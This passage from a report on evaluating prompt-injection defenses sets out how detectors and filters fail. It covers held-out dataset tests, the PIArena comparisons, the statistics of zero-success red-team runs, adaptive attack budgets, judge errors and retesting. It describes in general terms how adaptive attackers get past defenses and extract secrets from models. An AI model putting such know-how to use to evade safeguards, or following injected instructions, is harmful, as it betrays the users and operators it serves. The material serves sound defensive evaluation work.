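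Keeping a defense's design secret may also offer little protection. On one model, most of the adaptive attacks on MELON succeeded even when the attacker knew nothing about its design, though knowing the design helped.

A developer can publish a defense's limits in general terms without revealing every setting. Telling customers that a filter doesn't catch fluent jailbreaks reveals nothing new to attackers, since researchers reported this weakness in 2023. Publishing the filter's exact phrase list would help attackers more, especially those who reuse old templates and otherwise wouldn't know which words to change. Hall and colleagues also say that transparency doesn't require disclosing every detail. They describe the common practice of reporting a new, fixable flaw to the developer privately first and publishing it after a delay.

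### Unknown properties and matters of degree

A list of known properties can't include one that nobody has thought of. Chang and colleagues don't claim that their nine dimensions are complete, and they suggest adding others for images, audio and attacks that spread between agents. Their list also omits the document's length and the payload's position in it, which both clearly matter for text. A detector could pass tests in all 512 categories on short emails and still flag every long contract.

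Comparing lists can reveal some omissions. Damianakis and Psounis include the reason an attack gives the model to comply, which isn't one of Chang and colleagues' dimensions. They leave out how the text reaches the model, which Chang and colleagues divide into several dimensions. Damianakis and Psounis call their list's coverage a hypothesis that new attacks could disprove, and they set criteria for adding and removing classes.

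A longer list of attacks still won't make every defense complete. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on defenses that rewrite the input before it reaches the model. Under the paper's mathematical assumptions about the space of possible prompts, such a defense can't make every output strictly safe if it treats similar inputs similarly and preserves the model's usefulness. A defense can avoid this limit by giving up some usefulness, for example by blocking more text.

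A developer can deal with unknown attack properties by listing the attacks a defense covers and treating all others as uncovered, including those nobody has invented yet. The statement also has to give the test conditions, because a listed attack can still differ from the tested versions in a way the developer never varied, such as the length of the surrounding document.

Two-way labels also hide differences of degree. An attack in two pieces and one in 50 are both multi-payload, and a French sentence and a message in an unusual code may both need transformation for the same reviewer. Jain and colleagues' suffixes were all single-payload, but the share that passed the windowed filter ranged from 17% to 32% depending on suffix length. Adding categories would capture some of these differences, but the number of cases to test grows quickly. Using three categories per dimension instead of two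 would raise the number of pairwise combinations from 144 to 324 and full combinations from 512 to 19,683.

Developers can use numbers to supply the missing detail when a property has a natural scale. For example, they can say that a defense covers one payload of up to 20 tokens in a document of up to 500 words, and give the detection rate at several lengths. Wording has no natural scale, so developers should also state how many wordings they tried and who wrote them. If DataSentinel's developers had marked conditional attacks as covered after testing one wording, later attacks would have proved them wrong.

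## Testing a defense on attacks outside its assumptions

A developer can check a coverage statement with three kinds of test. The first takes the least work. It changes one property of an attack and keeps everything else the same, which shows whether the defense depends on that property. The second is a held-out test, which uses attacks from a source that the defense never trained on. The third takes the most work. It gives the stated assumptions to an attacker, who then searches for a way around them. It makes sense to run the tests in this order, because a few dozen edited examples can expose some flaws that would otherwise take a long search to find.

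### Changing one property at a time

A tester can check whether a detector depends on the payload's position by putting the same instruction at the start, middle and end of the same documents and keeping the threshold fixed. Any difference in detection rate then comes from the position. The documents must be the same because differences between them could also change the detection rate.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) applies this design to agents that call several tools in a row. The experiment plants an instruction in the output of the first tool, then the second and so on, using the same 20 scenarios and the same test for success each time. With 20 scenarios, one extra success raises the success rate by five percentage points, so a test this small can detect only large effects.

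Changing Chang and colleagues' nine dimensions one at a time takes ten versions of a case, including the original, while testing every combination takes 512. But two changes can affect the result together even when neither does alone, which is why *Confidently Wrong* tested every combination of wording and setting. Adding all 36 pairs of changes brings the total to 46 versions, which is manageable if a program does most of the rewriting.

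Changing an attack can also break it. If the protected model can't decode an instruction, a detector can miss it without harm. The tester therefore has to run each changed attack on the model without the defense to check that the attack still works.

### Giving every attack a harmless counterpart

Akhi's encoded prompts showed that a detector can catch nearly every attack by flagging all text of a certain form, harmless or not. The tester should therefore pair each changed attack with a harmless text changed in the same way, and report the detection rate and the false positive rate together.

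*AgentSecBench* (2026) pairs every attacked task with a clean version that keeps the user's instruction and the permitted content but leaves out the attacker's part, and it tests every defense on the same pairs. A defense that refuses everything will stop the attacks, but its results on the clean tasks will show how much legitimate work it blocks. For a detector, the clean version should often contain an ordinary instruction in place of the attack, as in Akhi's dataset. Otherwise the detector could pass by flagging every instruction.

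Shire and Kim took harmless prompts about security and similar subjects and changed only their form, for example by wrapping them in a data format or padding them with other text. Their DeBERTa detector flagged 38% of the original collection and 81% of the changed versions. The changed versions came from only part of the collection, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

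They also tested detectors on four specialized subjects. A DistilBERT classifier failed in opposite ways on two of them:

| Subject | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | 43.5% | 2.9% |
| Law | 99.2% | 25.4% |

The false positive rate for legal text varied a lot between training runs, so 25.4% is a rough figure. Still, the detector misses attacks in code and blocks legitimate work in legal text. These problems need different remedies, and a single score for all four subjects would have hidden both.

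### Holding out whole datasets

Developers usually test a classifier by cross-validation. They divide their examples into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. The test examples are new to the classifier but come from the same datasets as the training examples.

Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which withholds all the examples from one dataset, trains on the rest and tests on the withheld dataset. The benchmark had 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples, though Fomin merged two similar ones for this test. The detectors were linear probes, and the table gives their AUCs:

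| Model whose activations the probe reads | Cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation gave AUCs 0.080 to 0.165 higher than the stricter test did. The four detectors scored nearly the same under cross-validation but differed clearly on the stricter test.

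Some of the gap may come from how Fomin calculated the AUC, which pools scores from 17 classifiers, each trained without a different dataset. The same score may not mean the same thing from each classifier, a problem an operator using only one wouldn't have. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points on the six that had their own official test sets. Because the drop varies so much, a buyer can't correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount.

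### Why the classifiers did worse on new datasets

Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a classifier that recognizes the format of an email collection can label every email in it correctly without learning anything about attacks. The source is also easy to recognize. Fomin trained another classifier to name an example's dataset from the Llama probe's activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time.

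To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations into features that are easier to interpret. If a classifier gives feature *j* a weight of *wⱼ* when trained on everything and *wⱼ*⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when dataset *i* is missing, the feature's retention is

*rⱼ* = minᵢ ( *wⱼ*⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *wⱼ* )

For example, if the weight is normally 2 and falls to 0.4 when one particular dataset is missing, retention is at most 0.2. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. With other cutoffs, the share ranged from 14% to 56%.

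These features don't necessarily cause the gap. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts found on Llama, AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for their loss.

Fomin also tried seven standard fixes, including giving small datasets more weight and training the classifier to ignore which dataset an example came from. They changed the overall result by between -1.75 and +0.7 percentage points, so none came close to closing the gap. The worst fix removed the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, which raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one collection of injections and lowered it by 34.4 on another. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks.

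### Holding out a type of attack

Withholding one dataset reveals little about how a detector handles unfamiliar attacks if a similar dataset stays in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests. Accuracy on the two was 71.1% when Fomin withheld them one at a time, but 44.6% when the classifier had trained on neither. For jailbreaks, the same change lowered accuracy by only one point. A developer who wants to know how a detector handles an unfamiliar type of attack should withhold every dataset of that type.

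Held-out tests also require knowing what the detector trained on. The developer knows, but a buyer of ProtectAI v2 can't check all of its training data, so they would have to write or collect new examples. Fomin warns that a small gap is not evidence that a detector can resist an adaptive attacker.

### Rankings that depend on the test

A held-out test can change which detector looks best, as well as how good it looks. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several detectors on the same 694 prompts and compared them in four settings. They repeated the training with three different divisions of the data and averaged the results. The table shows the share of attacks that three detectors caught at a false positive rate of 1%. The first looks only at words and pairs of words, and the other two are fine-tuned language models:

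| Test | Word counts | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training datasets | 28% | 55% | 74% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions from other datasets | 11% | 44% | 34% |
| Injections and harmless look-alikes from NotInject | 23% | 11% | 35% |
| A larger, ordinary collection of injections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

RoBERTa did better than DeBERTa in the second test and much worse in the third, where even the word counts beat it.

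The ranking on look-alikes also depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. The word-count detector had the best macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless text), at 0.81 compared with 0.73 for DeBERTa. At a 10% false positive rate, it caught 75% of the attacks and DeBERTa caught 64%. At 1%, the strictest setting, DeBERTa caught more, so an operator who chose by macro-F1 would have missed more attacks at that rate.

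In the look-alike test, LLM Guard, a ready-made tool that uses ProtectAI v2, caught none of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate. Yet on the ordinary collection of injections, it caught more attacks at both rates than the main detectors in the comparison. A vendor could truthfully advertise the second result without mentioning the first.

The small differences in the table mean little. DeBERTa's 35% on look-alikes has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the three training runs. The first test also has only 40 harmless prompts, so one false alarm is a rate of 2.5%, and its "1%" column therefore means no false alarms. Because the four tests differ in both their attacks and their harmless text, they can reveal a weakness but not which property causes it. A follow-up test that varies only one property can help find the cause.

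### PIArena, a shared platform

Developers often test their defenses on different tasks and attacks, so published results are hard to compare. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a platform that can run any defense against any of its attacks and datasets. They tested eight defenses on 13 datasets, with a small Qwen model doing the tasks. The fixed attacks were a bare instruction and a template that combines several known tricks. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrote the instruction using feedback from the defense.

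| Defense | Task score without attack (out of 100) | Success of fixed template | Success of bare instruction | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 72% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74 | 4% | 11% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58 | 7% | 4% | 21% |
| DataFilter | 63 | 22% | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 74 | 58% | 50% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 55 | 12% | 26% | 45% |
| Prompt Guard | 66 | 25% | 30% | 92% |
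| Attention Tracker | 15 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 72 | 22% | 27% | 79% |

PISanitizer and DataFilter try to remove injections from the text, and SecAlign++ trains the protected model to ignore them. Attention Tracker would look like the best defense without the first column, because it stopped nearly every attack, but it also blocked so much harmless text that the system was almost useless.

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Prompt Guard stopped every template attack on a collection of short reading questions but let 83% succeed on government reports, perhaps because of their length. PISanitizer lowered attack success from 42% to 7% on AgentDojo, but on WASP, a benchmark of web pages, the rate was 38% with it and 37% without. On two older benchmarks, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Attention Tracker let no attacks through, so a developer who used only those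 benchmarks would have had no reason to test further.

Geng and colleagues also tested an attack that plants false information in documents the model uses to answer questions. The attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defense and just as often with PIGuard. SecAlign++ reduced the success rate to 58% and DataSentinel to 44%. Like the altered reviews that DataSentinel missed, these documents may contain no instruction for a defense to find.

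The fixed attacks had one attempt per case, while the adaptive attack could try many versions and stop at the first success. Some of PISanitizer's increase from 11% to 86% may therefore come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a tester tries 300 attacks on a defense and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is

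(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 4.9%. A rate of 1% or more would therefore produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper limit at roughly 3/*n*.

Ruling out lower rates takes many more attempts. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), it takes about 3,000 to show that a rate is below one in a thousand, but the largest of the eight test suites it reviewed had 2,100 prompts. A model with a true failure rate of one in a thousand would still pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time. *DefenseComposer* (2026) notes that no successful attacks in 40 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 8.8%.

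The calculation also requires independent attempts. If the 300 attacks are 30 rewordings of each of 10 instructions, the rewordings of an instruction may succeed or fail together. If they always do, the tester has only 10 independent results, and the upper limit is 26%. *Cortex* (2026), a report on coding agents, likewise counts an adaptive attack with several rounds as one trial. By that rule, 300 separate searches that all fail support a limit of about 1%, but only for the search method, budget and kind of task tested.

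### Why an attacker who chooses is different

The 1% limit applies to attacks drawn at random from the same distribution as the test. If type *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of the test attacks and succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, the test measures

*p* = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*

Suppose conditional attacks make up 0.5% of the distribution and always succeed, while all other attacks fail. The overall success rate is 0.5%, and a random sample of 300 attacks has a 22% chance of containing no conditional attacks, in which case the tester would report that no attack succeeded. An attacker who knew about the weakness would use only conditional attacks and succeed every time.

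If a distribution leaves out a type of attack, sampling from it can't show how well the defense handles that type, however large the sample. Running 30,000 attacks instead of 300 would tighten the limit for familiar attacks a hundredfold but wouldn't cover any new types. Random samples are still a reasonable guide to automated attacks that reuse old material, as long as they resemble what the operator receives.

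### Giving an adaptive attacker a budget

In an adaptive test, the attacker searches for attacks that get past the defense instead of sampling them at random. The attacker should start with the coverage statement, because each assumption it lists about attack shape is one to try violating. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* proposes a protocol for such tests in which the tester also reports how many tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much computation the defense adds.

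A failed search doesn't prove that the statement is true, because another attacker or a longer search might have succeeded. A resistance rate therefore means little without the attack budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model withstood 87% of attacks limited to 150 queries, but only 66% when attackers could use the full budget.

A short test can also give a false ranking. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all of their secrets within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but eventually did the same. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself failed, while a filter in the application's code that checked the model's replies let no secrets through in 15,000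 attacks. The rule of three would put that filter's failure rate below 0.02%, but the rule assumes independent attacks, and many of these grew out of earlier ones.

The tester should fix the budget and the stopping rule before starting. Otherwise, they may be tempted to stop once a favored defense has survived for a while, or to keep going until a rival's defense breaks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the attacker stops when the attack succeeds, the budget runs out or the program has no new candidates. If many searches end because there are no new candidates, the attacker may have been too weak to use its full budget.

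The right budget depends on the application. A tester can set it by considering what an attacker could gain and how soon the operator would notice. If an application suspends accounts after 20 blocked messages, an attacker gets about 20 attempts per account, and the test should allow for several accounts. That limit offers no protection if the attacker can download the detector and practice on a private copy. The tester can avoid relying on one guess by reporting attack success at several budgets, as *AutoPI* (2026) does.

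Cost still limits how much testing most developers can do. Testing one defense on 100 tasks with 150 queries each takes 15,000 runs, and an agent may call a model several times per run. Leave-one-dataset-out testing needs only one extra training run per dataset. This took Fomin minutes with a simple probe but could be expensive for a large classifier. A developer with little money could run the one-property tests on everything and save the adaptive search for the assumptions that matter most.

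### Counting attempts and judging success

Two attack success rates can differ just because one attacker had more attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a comparison in which one jailbreak method was scored on a single final attempt per request and the other on the best of 392. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time.

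They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a version of Llama 2 with no jailbreak, sampling 50 replies to each at a setting that makes word choice very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same requests, although with a different judge. An adaptive test should therefore include a control with the same number of attempts but no feedback, as *Adaptive Adversaries* did.

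Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can distort a comparison too. If the true success rate is *α*, and the judge correctly recognizes a share *T* of successes but also counts a share *F* of failures as successes, the measured rate will average

*Tα* + *F*(1 − *α*)

Suppose attacks on two systems both succeed half the time. On the first system, a judge labels 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones as successes, so it reports a 60% success rate. On the second, it labels 76% and 16% as successes, so it reports 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on both systems, yet the second looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each method of attack.

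### When to test again

A new version of the protected model can change what happens when a separate text detector misses an attack, even though the score the detector gives to an email stays the same. In Geng and colleagues' test without added defenses, the bare instruction succeeded 92% of the time on GPT-4o and 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks saved from the old model can show whether known vulnerabilities remain, but they can't replace a new search because such attacks often transfer poorly.

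Detectors that read activations depend directly on the model and need to be retested from scratch whenever the model changes. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent when it read Llama's activations and none when it read those of the smaller Qwen model.

Retraining a detector on the same data can change its behavior. Shire and Kim trained their DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random starting conditions, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The lowest false positive rate each version could reach on harmless security-related prompts from public collections, while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above, ranged from 15% to 31%. An operator who installs an update should therefore measure the false positive rate again and not assume that the old threshold still suits the detector.

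A fix needs testing on examples from a different source than the ones used to make it. Shire and Kim added harmless security-related prompts to the training data to reduce false alarms. This almost eliminated false alarms on prompts that researchers had written for the benchmark, but many remained on prompts from public collections. If they had rerun only the test on the researchers' prompts, the problem would have looked solved.
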